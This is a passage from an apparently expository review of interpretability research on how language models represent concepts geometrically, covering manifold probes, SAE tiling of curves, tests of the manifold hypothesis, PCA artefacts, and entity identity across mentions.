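- **Interpolation.** The vectors for 300 and 400 were enough to estimate the one for 350 without training it.
- **Local transfer.** A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 could be reused on nearby pairs of means, but its performance fell as the pairs moved further along the range.

A probe for unrelated categories, such as animal species, could pass the separability check even though no smooth structure would connect its vectors. The drop in transfer across values shows that no single direction works equally well over the whole range, but it doesn't test whether the representation is stable over time. To test that, one would train the whole family of probes at one position and evaluate it at another.

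Sarfati and colleagues stress that the probe vectors describe the directions useful for telling values apart, not the curve on which the activations lie. Those directions also depend on the noise that a probe has to avoid. The difference shows up in the character-counting results, where six directions held 95% of the variance of the average activations but only 82% of the variance of the probe vectors.

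Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, offers a way to get from one to the other. His Manifold Probe assumes that each activation is a sum,

h = φ(z) + everything else

and that everything else is statistically independent of z. An ordinary regression probe has a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe learns the target as well, in two stages:

1. Find the function f(z) that a linear probe can predict best, by minimizing the sum of (f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² over all examples, plus penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. Then find the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
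2. For each function fₖ, use regression in the opposite direction, from fₖ(z) to the activations, to find the vector uₖ along which the model encodes it.

The estimated curve is then

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. Songs from the 1960s differ from songs from the 2010s in genre as well as date, so part of a curve for time may reflect genre instead.

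Modell tried the method on Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and with 17,381 places in the United States. He took the activation at the last token of each name and used half the examples for training. For time, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year. After he rotated the first five functions to make them easier to interpret, they roughly picked out decades, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test data. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states, which an ordinary probe for latitude and longitude would have missed.

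Modell also steered the model along the time curve. For 1,400 works, he added a multiple of φ(z) for a target year at the last token of the title and measured the probability that the model would give a release date within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out, and disappeared by layer 20. Steering barely changed how likely the model was to answer with a year at all, except when the target was in the 1950s. So the curve influences the output, at least at the token where he fitted it. For the largest models, he estimates that the method may need tens of thousands of labelled examples.

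### Comparing candidate shapes

The methods so far produce a curve and leave researchers to decide what it resembles. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from the other end. They list candidate shapes, including a line, a logarithmic line, a circle and a set of separate clusters, and express each as a rule for the distance d between two labels. For a circle, with dates running from 0 to 1 over the year, the rule is

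d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the difference between the dates. This gives 2 for dates half a year apart and almost 0 for 31 December and 1 January. The method then looks for a linear map W from the activations to three dimensions that reproduces these distances, by minimizing the sum over all pairs of

(‖W(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² − d²)²

Finally, the researchers compute the remaining mismatch, called stress, on examples they did not use to fit W, and choose the shape with the lowest stress.

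Tiblias and colleagues applied this method to short passages about three people and what each did on some date. Across three families of open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, dates usually fitted a circle best and durations a logarithmic line. They caution that the durations they used were spaced logarithmically, which may have produced the logarithmic fit.

The shape also depended on the question. The activations at the last token formed a circle of dates when the passage ended with a question about who came first, but clusters when the same passage ended with a question about who was born in spring. The dates came before the question, so their activations were identical in both cases, and the difference arose at the last token.

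This could be evidence against a stable code, or the last token may encode a different property, the season instead of the date, just as Othello-GPT encodes "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the exact date is still present at the last token and, if so, whether it lies on the same circle as before.

Several shapes often fit almost equally well, so Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times to find which one consistently scored best for each task. This shows which candidate fits slightly better than the others, but all the candidates could be wrong, and the researchers suggest that models may hold several shapes at once. Random labels fitted much worse than real ones, so the method doesn't find a shape in everything.

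Their test gives some evidence that the model uses the shapes. Adding noise to the date's activations in as few as two of the fitted dimensions lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. But they added the noise in the first layer, where an activation depends mostly on the word itself, so the noise may only have obscured which month the word named.

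Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) give another example of a shape that depends on the prompt. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, they tested whether seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters represent stars and constellations on a sphere. They used 188 objects and 25 unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is", none of which mentioned coordinates. They fitted a linear map from the top eight PCA directions to the true positions of all the objects but one, then used it to predict the position of the one left out. In six of the models, R² reached 65% to 85% at the best layers, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, roughly the radius of a constellation.

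A flat star chart has to cut the sky somewhere, which puts neighbouring objects on opposite edges. The researchers found no such cut in the distances between activations. But the sphere almost vanished from the top eight directions when the sentences were about something else, such as an object's temperature or age. It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. The sphere was much harder to recover in the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, yet that model placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree when the researchers asked for coordinates directly.

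### Curves split across SAE features

All of these methods need labels, and it is easy to choose the wrong ones. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first, when they used only probing and patching. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They found the character count by examining features from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE and needs no labels. Ten features responded to the position in the line, each over a limited range. On the word "called" in the aluminium passage, one feature that covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another that covers 45 to 65 were both active. Together, the ten features closely reproduced the curve of 150 averages, with slight kinks.

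Bhalla and colleagues worked out how SAEs can represent a curve in general. An SAE *captures* a curve if one small group of features reconstructs every point on it. Otherwise the features *tile* it, each covering a stretch. Tiling takes two forms, which they call shattering and dilution:

| Regime | Features active at a point on the curve | How the features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere | Active at the same time |
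| Shattering | A different group for each stretch | One is active only when the others are not |
| Dilution | Overlapping groups, with many redundant features | A mixture of both |

On synthetic data with known shapes, the number of features an SAE could use at once determined the outcome. Too few led to shattering, too many led to dilution, and a number in between led to capture. The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B and found dilution. The SAEs needed far more features to reconstruct a curve well than the number of dimensions it occupied. Among the features for calendar years, many responded to the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives temperature as an example. The feature "Cold weather and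 its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other.

If a story moves from winter to summer, the SAE feature for cold switches off and the one for heat switches on, although the model's code for temperature has not changed. A researcher who followed only the cold feature would conclude that the model had stopped representing temperature. To avoid such mistakes, researchers need to know which features belong to the same curve.

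Comparing the features' directions does not reveal this, because features for neighbouring stretches need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of activity instead. They marked each feature as on (sᵢ = +1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ)

The terms bᵢ account for how often each feature is active overall, so Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features. Strong negative links count as well as strong positive ones, because features that cover different stretches of a curve exclude each other. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The researchers regard the method as a workaround, because features that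 respond to several things at once blur the groups.

### Shapes that belong to another concept

A curve that fits the activations well may reflect a property other than the one researchers labelled. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. If a model represents 21, a probe for the last digit can succeed by reading the 21, and any shape it finds may belong to that product rather than to the last digit. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They had three open models, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3.1 8B, add and multiply two-digit numbers. They took all activations at the equals sign, just before the answer.

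Their study separates four claims, and tests each one for many combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing:

- **The concept is decodable.** This held for 89% of 1,620 combinations without preprocessing.
- **The activations form a particular shape.** In all 338 cases with a clear winner, the shape was a torus or a "ribbon", meaning a helix whose radius changes with the value.
- **The concept owns the shape.** The researchers removed the directions of related concepts, which they had listed in advance, and fitted the shape again. The evidence for it rose in only 19% of 1,330 cases. In the other 81%, they classed the shape as inherited from a related concept.
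- **The output depends on the shape.** Removing all the directions that the probe used lowered the model's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Removing only those that the shape occupied lowered it by 7.7 points.

Some of the inherited shapes follow from the arithmetic. The product of two numbers' last digits determines the last digit of the full product, so the average activations for that last digit are mixtures of the averages for the product of the last digits, and its shape could hardly count as its own. Whether a shape counts as inherited also depends on which related concepts the researchers listed. Still, the result points to a risk in cross-time tests, where a probe for one concept could keep working through a whole text because a different, related concept has a stable code.

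By the researchers' threshold, the model's output depended on inherited shapes about as often as on owned ones (42% and 41% of cases, respectively). Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met the criteria for all four claims, partly because each test had a strict threshold.

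## Whether these structures are manifolds in the mathematical sense

Interpretability researchers use the word "manifold" loosely. Bhalla and colleagues write in a footnote that the term is partly convention and "partly hope". The strict mathematical meaning would be useful if it applied, because a concept would then need the same number of coordinates at every value, and nearby values would always have nearby representations along a smooth path.

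### What the definition requires

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives a practical definition of a d-dimensional manifold as a smooth shape in which d coordinates are enough to locate any point among its neighbours, with the same d everywhere. A circle has dimension 1, although it lies in a plane, because a single angle locates each point. The surface of a ball has dimension 2. A shape is smooth if, near every point, it is well approximated by a flat space called the tangent space, which is a line for a curve and a plane for a surface.

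A line joined to a sheet, like a pencil standing on a desk, does not form a manifold. Points on the line need one coordinate and points on the sheet need two, but neither one nor two coordinates work where they meet. Two surfaces joined at a single pinch point also fail the definition, because removing that point splits its neighbourhood into two pieces, which never happens when you remove a point from a flat sheet. A surface with a cusp, or sharp tip, fails only the smoothness condition. Two coordinates still locate every point near the tip, but the surface has no tangent plane there.

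The ends of a curve are a milder problem. A curve representing the years 1900 to 1999 has two endpoints, and the neighbourhood of each extends in only one direction. Mathematicians call such a shape a manifold with boundary, and most of the theory still applies.

### Counting neighbours

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) turned the definition of a manifold into a statistical test and applied it to the tables of starting vectors in four older open models.

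The test uses the relation between dimension and volume. If points fill a sheet evenly, a disc of twice the radius contains four times as many of them. In a solid, a ball of twice the radius contains eight times as many. In general, the number N(r) of tokens within distance r of a given token grows roughly as r to the power d, so

log N(r) = d × log r + constant

If tokens lie on a manifold of dimension d, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token should grow roughly as r^d, which is a straight line with slope d on a plot with logarithmic axes. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, for instance, the slope is about 53. If the slope changes significantly as r grows, with a p-value below 0.001, Robinson and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the tokens form a manifold near that point.

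A thin strip would complicate the first test. A small circle on the strip contains a two-dimensional patch, but a circle much wider than the strip contains something close to a line, so the slope falls from 2 to 1 as the radius grows. The researchers therefore ran a second test for a more general structure, called a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise. The table gives the results of the first test and the median slopes at smaller and larger radii.

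| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The second test rejected the fibre bundle at 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

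It is unclear how far the 195 rejections in the table exceed chance. If the threshold of 0.001 applies to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 165 rejections among 164,543 tokens. Robinson and colleagues write that the smallest p-value they report for each model accounts for multiple testing. If the p-values in their lists of tokens are uncorrected, only seven tokens remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides an overall threshold (here 0.05) by the number of tests. Two of these are in GPT-2, three in Llemma and one each in Mistral and Pythia. Every model therefore keeps at least one rejection, and a single real violation is enough to fail the definition, because it applies at every point.

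Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings cause some of the irregularities. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" completes "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But the GPT-2 list also includes "playground", "handwritten" and "Disney", which less obviously have several meanings. Words with several meanings are common in English, so a few examples are weak evidence without a count of such words among the tokens that passed.

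The researchers also proved a theorem about whether singularities, such as cusps and pinch points, can reach a model's output. Let w be the number of tokens in the context window, ℓ the length of each vector, d the dimension of some manifold that contains all the token vectors, and m the number of output tokens that someone collects. If

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

then a generic transformer carries a copy of the space of input sequences into its output, singularities included. "Generic" means that the exceptions are negligible among all possible transformers. For Mistral, with d = 48 and w = ℓ = 4,096, the condition holds from 97 output tokens. With the dimensions for smaller radii, Pythia also meets the condition, while GPT-2 and Llemma do not. With those for larger radii, all four do.

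From this, Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses. They did not test this on actual responses, and training could produce one of the exceptions. The copy in the theorem also preserves only topological features, such as branches and pinches, and not distances, so it does not imply that a small change to the prompt changes the response a lot.

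### What the test leaves open

Each rejection could mean either that the tokens have a singularity there or that they lie on a manifold that curves more sharply than the test allows. Robinson and colleagues set the limit on curvature by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. The test needs some limit, because without one every finite data set would pass. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a single curve can pass through all the points of any finite data set, and that the separate points are themselves a manifold of dimension 0.

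Robinson and colleagues also stress that passing the test doesn't show that the tokens around a point form a manifold. The neighbourhoods aren't very local, either. At a slope of 53, the number of tokens within the radius would rise from one to GPT-2's entire vocabulary while the radius grew by only 23%, so the nearest tokens would be almost as far away as the most distant ones.

The test's more important limit for feature manifolds is that it covers the whole vocabulary at once. If a model represented months on a perfect loop and colours on a perfect sheet, the vocabulary would have dimension 1 near "March" and dimension 2 near "turquoise". It would not be a manifold, even though the months and the colours each formed one. The test also covers only the starting vectors, which contain nothing about where the apple is or whether a statement is true. The result rules out a smooth, gently curved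 vocabulary but leaves open whether the activations for one concept form a manifold.

### Curves that PCA produces from ordered data

Most of the evidence for individual feature manifolds comes from PCA plots, and PCA tends to turn any smoothly ordered data into neat curves. A small example shows how. Take seven items on a ring, such as the days of the week, and give each a vector of length 1. Let the dot product of two vectors, their similarity, depend only on the number of steps between the items around the ring:

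| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

After PCA subtracts the average vector, the directions it finds come in pairs. The eigenvalue of a direction measures the variance along it.

| Directions | Eigenvalue of each | Share of variance for the pair | Pattern around the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.434 | 72% | One wave |
| 3 and 4 | 0.317 | 16% | Two waves |
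| 5 and 6 | 0.248 | 12% | Three waves |

Along the first two directions, item j has coordinates 0.64 cos(2πj/7) and 0.64 sin(2πj/7), so the seven items lie on a circle. The waves appear because moving every item one place around the ring leaves all the similarities unchanged, and sine and cosine waves are the patterns that keep their form under such a shift. Any other similarities that fall steadily with distance around the ring would also produce a circle, so the circle contains no information beyond the similarities.

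The two-dimensional plot also distorts distances. The squared distance between neighbours is 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8 in the full space but only 0.31 in the plot. For items three steps apart, the values are 1.8 and 1.56, so the plot shrinks small distances much more than large ones. The missing part lies in the other four directions, where the loop weaves back and forth. Modell and colleagues saw similar weaving when they added a third dimension to the rings for days and months.

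Items on a line with two ends produce an arch instead of a circle. Psychologists call this the Guttman effect, and the statistician David Kendall came across it in 1970 while working on how to order archaeological finds. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explained it using votes in the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed in 669 votes in 2005, and rescaled the results so that large disagreements counted for less. They then mapped the members using multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA, and the map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

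In the mathematical model of the votes, the members stand on a straight line from left to right. The method would recover that line if it used exact distances. The horseshoe appears because the method is accurate only about members who are close together and treats all distant pairs as about equally far apart. Similarities in a language model can level off in the same way if, for example, 1900 and 1960 are about as unrelated as 1900 and 1990.

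The order along such an arch can still be real. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data*, a study of gene activity in single cells, found the horseshoe in data with a gradual progression from one cell to the next, but not in simulated data where the cells formed separate blocks. The paper therefore treats the horseshoe as meaningful. If so, an arch is evidence of gradual change, but how it bends depends partly on how similarity falls with distance.

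### Smooth paths from random steps

These effects matter especially for activations collected in sequence. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, took 1,000 random steps in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Such a walk has no pattern, but positions close in time share most of their steps and are therefore similar. PCA turned the walk into smooth waves, and plots of one component against another showed elegant looping curves. In the limit of a long walk in very many dimensions, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

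6 / (π²k²)

which gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A plot in which two components hold three quarters of the variance can therefore come from pure noise.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The purposeful drunkard*, applies the warning to transformers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's activations from layer to layer may look like a random walk, and a smooth curve in the plot may not be evidence of how the model processes the token. The same caution applies to paths across token positions. Song and Zhong's spiral of average activations, for example, shows that the averages change gradually with position, but PCA could produce a similar shape from many kinds of gradual drift.

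Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", in which PCA finds waves in signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes how time shifts do this. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i does so with a small delay or lead τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

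aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where aᵢ is the strength of the response and z′ is the slope of the signal. The second term adds a new direction, although the neurons all encode one quantity. The shifts arise when researchers combine neurons from separate recording sessions. Researchers can save every entry of a model's activation in a single run, so this particular cause need not affect them, but smoothness alone can still produce waves.

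PCA can also hide a change in the code. If a researcher fits PCA separately at position 6 and at position 600, the plots will show the same circle whenever the similarities between the days are the same, even if the circle lies along completely different directions. The researcher needs a cross-time test, which reuses the directions from one position at the other, to tell an identical code from a rotated one.

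### Shapes inherited from text

The similarities themselves have to come from somewhere. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words occur near each other. They started with word embeddings, older and simpler models that learn one fixed vector per word from these counts. To a good approximation, such a model fits the dot product of two word vectors to

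log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. In English Wikipedia, the value for two months depends mainly on the time between them. The months therefore have the same symmetry as the seven items on the ring, and PCA gives the same kind of waves.

If the similarity falls exponentially with distance, the theory also predicts the size of each wave. For a cycle with many items, the wave that repeats n times has an amplitude proportional to

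√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly the similarity falls. Slow waves are larger, so the first two components show a circle and later ones add ripples. Historical years, which have two ends, give an open curve with ripples. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles about them disturb the regular pattern.

Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. They derived the theory only for word embeddings, so the case for applying it to language models rests on this similarity. Some of Gemma's geometry also comes from the way the model splits years into separate digits, which makes the activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar even though the years are a century apart.

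The circle of months does not depend on sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues reset the co-occurrence counts for every pair of months to the level expected by chance, the months still appeared in the right order around a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The order comes from how often each month occurs near other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

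The order of the months is real information about the world, and the model can learn it without doing calendar arithmetic. Finding that the months form a circle does not show that the model uses the circle, and later layers can change the starting geometry. "May" is out of place among the months in word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they fitted the PCA directions. In Gemma, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the months became more circular from layer to layer. Context can therefore correct at least one irregularity caused by a double meaning, which is another reason not to assume that Robinson and colleagues' result applies to activations.

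### Limits of dimension estimates

Binnie and colleagues argue that a data set has no intrinsic dimension of its own. Only the underlying shape the data came from has one, and researchers have to assume something about that shape, such as a limit on its curvature, before they can estimate its dimension. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption, even though it seems more objective than judging a plot by eye. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a result by Kim and colleagues that shows how much the assumption helps. For well-behaved manifolds with bounded curvature, the best possible estimator's worst-case chance of getting the dimension wrong shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

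The estimated dimension can depend heavily on the settings. One standard rule applies PCA and counts the eigenvalues that exceed some fraction of the largest. For the seven items on the ring, a fraction of one half gives 2 dimensions, one fifth gives 4, and one tenth gives 6, although the ring itself has dimension 1. Researchers normally apply the rule to small neighbourhoods, where a curve is nearly straight, but seven points are too few for that. Binnie and colleagues found that settings tuned to benchmark data sets were often overfitted and might not work well elsewhere.

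The estimates also depend on scale. In the table of token dimensions, Mistral's median falls from 48 at smaller radii to 6 at larger ones. High estimates are especially doubtful, because the number of points needed to fill a region grows exponentially with its dimension. Llemma's median of 4,096 equals the full length of its vectors, and 32,016 tokens are far too few to fill a space with that many dimensions. *HomID* (2025) describes another source of error that earlier benchmarks had largely neglected, which is that some shapes extend much further in some directions than in others. The ring is a mild example, since its first pair of directions has 4.5 times the variance of its second.

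Comparing two estimates of dimension is safer than trusting either one alone, as long as both use the same sample size and settings. Even then, a rise in estimated dimension with token position, like the one Lubana and colleagues report, could reflect more noise at later positions as well as a more complex shape.

### What seven or twelve points can establish

A plot of the weekdays has only seven points, because no day lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The viewer draws the loop that connects the points, and many other curves and surfaces would also pass through them.

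Bhalla and colleagues' steering experiment does not show that the representations form a continuous curve. A transformer's output probabilities are a continuous function of its activations, so they change without a jump along any gradual path between two activations. A stronger test would be to move the activation along the proposed curve from Monday to Thursday and check that Tuesday and Wednesday become the most likely answers in turn. Researchers could also use concepts with finer values, such as times of day or the 365 dates of the year, and check whether the new points fall on a curve fitted to the old ones.

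A few points can establish order, however. The seven days of the week can be arranged around a ring in 360 distinct ways, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so random placement would put them in the right order once in 360 tries. The twelve months can be arranged in almost 20 million ways.

For values on a finer scale, a continuous curve is a reasonable description, not just an ordering. Gurnee and colleagues' 150 averages for character counts lie close together compared with the bends of the curve, and substituting one count for another changed the model's predictions. However, individual activations scatter around these averages.

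All these cases fit a weaker description from Bhalla and colleagues, who refer to curved, low-dimensional structures on which representations "appear to lie". For weekdays, this means seven clusters in the right order around a ring, and for character counts, a densely sampled curve that the model uses. A test of stability over time needs only labelled values with measurable positions, so that researchers can check whether Tuesday's cluster is in the same place, along the same directions, later in the text. Neither the test nor the two examples require a tangent at every point or the same dimension everywhere.

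## How activations identify an entity across its mentions

"Tuesday" refers to the same day of the week wherever it occurs, so its mentions are easy to compare across a text. Names are harder to compare because "Washington" can refer to a president, a city or a state, and a text may introduce the president by his full name and later call him "the general". To follow him, a model needs to represent two kinds of identity. His general identity connects him to what the model learned about him in training. His identity within the text, such as being the second person introduced, connects him to the information about him in that text. An invented character called Bob has only an identity within the text.

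With a stable code for general identity, mentions of the president would produce similar activations across all texts. A stable code for identity within a text would mark "the second person introduced" the same way, regardless of who that person is or how many tokens come before them.

### One entity under several names

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, split the problem of general identity into ambiguity, where one name refers to several entities ("Georgia" is both a country and a US state), and variability, where one entity has several names (the same rugby team is called "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby"). They measured ambiguity by how evenly a name's uses are spread over entities, and variability by the share of characters that must change to turn one name into another.

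They used about 160,000 English sentences with labels for the entities mentioned, and took the activation at the last token of each name. This activation contains nothing about the words after the name, so they gave the model each sentence twice in a row and used the activation from the second copy. Their scores therefore apply to mentions whose context the model has already processed. A first mention in ordinary text may be more ambiguous.

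To score the activations, the researchers formed a cluster around each entity's average activation and measured its purity and inverse purity. Purity is the share of mentions in the cluster that refer to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that fall in the cluster. If a cluster for Obama contains ten mentions, eight of which refer to him, and the data contain 16 mentions of him in all, purity is 80% and inverse purity is 50%. The final score, F1, combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

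In spaces with many dimensions, even random vectors got nearly perfect scores, so Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to 20 dimensions, where random vectors scored almost zero. Llama-2 7B still reached an F1 of 0.90. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the reduction method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities, whereas the researchers generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions. Older word vectors, which the researchers reduced in the same way as the activations, are a fairer baseline, and the language models clearly beat them too.

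Averaged over levels of difficulty, the five models' best layers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names and between 0.66 and 0.8 for entities with varied names. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. The score for varied names rose from 0.30 to 0.81 and then fell in later layers, perhaps because those layers are used to predict the next word. The representations of the two Georgias overlapped at layer 0 and were clearly separate by layer 8. Very different names for the same entity remained difficult, with a score of only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

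A linear probe that predicted the entity from the same 20 dimensions also reached an F1 of about 0.9. One set of directions therefore works for mentions in many sentences, which would be impossible if the whole code changed with context. However, the probe may rely on a part of the code that stays fixed while other parts change, as in the earlier example of a rotating code with a weaker fixed copy. Sakata and colleagues did not train on early mentions and test on late ones, and they left out sentences of more than 500 tokens, so their result is only weak evidence about stability over a long document.

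They tested whether the model can use these activations. They gave Llama-2 13B a prompt asking whether X refers to A or B, where A and B were entities such as San Diego and San Francisco, and replaced the activation at X with the activation for one of them. With activations from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did somewhat better on entities whose activations were better separated, but the correlation was only 0.18.

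In another experiment, Llama-2 7B completed sentences such as "[X] was founded in" using different names for the same organisation. For 20 organisations whose alternative names were similar, the most common answer made up 71% of the answers on average. For 20 whose names were very different, it made up 39%. Mixed-up activations could cause this inconsistency, but so could obscure names. A model may give a different founding date for "Taugrés" because that name was rare in its training data.

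### Rebuilding a name from one activation

Researchers usually probe the activation at the last token of a name, assuming it represents the whole entity. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on names of several tokens. They took the activation at the last token, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and fed it back into the same model as if it were a token's starting vector. They also added a trained vector that prompts the model to write out a name. They trained one vector for each layer and left the model unchanged.

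The best models, with up to 7 billion parameters, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When random three-token sequences replaced the names, the best-performing model, Phi-2, reproduced only 9%. So the last token of a name usually carries more information about the preceding tokens than the last token of an arbitrary phrase does. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length. For common names, the activation at the last token is often enough to reproduce the whole name, almost as if the name were a single item in the vocabulary.

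When the researchers also gave Phi-2 the original passage, its score rose from 64% to 93%. The model could then copy the missing parts of the name from the earlier tokens. A probe that fails on the last token of a rare name may therefore miss information that the model can retrieve from other tokens.

Exact spelling is a poor measure of identity, though. As Morand and colleagues acknowledge, the test counts a failure if the activation at "NYC" leads the model to write "New York City". A model that gave every name for an entity the same activation would do badly, because it could not tell which spelling to produce. The 65% therefore shows how much of the name the activation preserves, not whether two names for one entity have similar activations. In one example that does bear on similarity, the method produced "Paris" from a late-layer activation at "Lights" in the phrase "The City of Lights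 iconic landmark".

Averaging the activations over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to reconstruct but the facts about the entity harder to recover. A linear map fitted to the last-token activations of 50 landmarks gave the right country for 74% of the other landmarks, and averaged activations gave lower accuracy. Studies that average over tokens can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model than studies that use the last token.

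### Neurons for particular entities

Some of this information may depend on single neurons. A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward block, which responds to a pattern in the activation and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one entity, which they call entity cells. They ran seven models on phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. After rescaling each neuron's activity z by its usual level and spread, they ranked the neurons by

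S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score is high for neurons that respond strongly and equally to every phrase about the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of 200 well-known entities.

The researchers then reversed the sign of a neuron's activity and amplified it. Doing this to Obama's neuron reduced a normalized score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons had a similarly specific effect. In the opposite experiment, they replaced the name in a question with X, gave X an average activation for entities, and switched on one entity's neurons. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they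 switched on another entity's neurons. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which probably raised the 63.3% figure.

One neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", another for variants of "FBI", and a third for "Paris" in several languages. These three examples show that a neuron can be stable across an entity's names, but not how often this happens. In models from other families, the researchers could often find candidate neurons, but the neurons' effects and their stability across spellings were much less consistent.

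Yona and colleagues' full list also assigns the same neuron to some different entities. This is reasonable for Japan and the Empire of Japan, but Madrid also shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the last token, so some of these neurons may respond to a name, in any spelling or language, more than to the entity it refers to. The ranking may also introduce errors, because the researchers used only two phrases per entity, and a neuron can respond equally to two phrases by chance.

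### Sentences with the same meaning

Stability across wording can also be studied for whole sentences. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, built 1,400 groups, each with one original sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", and one of the other sentences asks about France's currency. They recorded the change in the last token's activation from the original to each variant, and looked for directions v that maximize

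λ = (vᵀ S_changed v) / (vᵀ S_paraphrase v)

Each S summarizes how much one kind of variant moves the activation, and in which directions. A large λ means that the activation moves along v when the meaning changes but hardly at all when only the wording changes.

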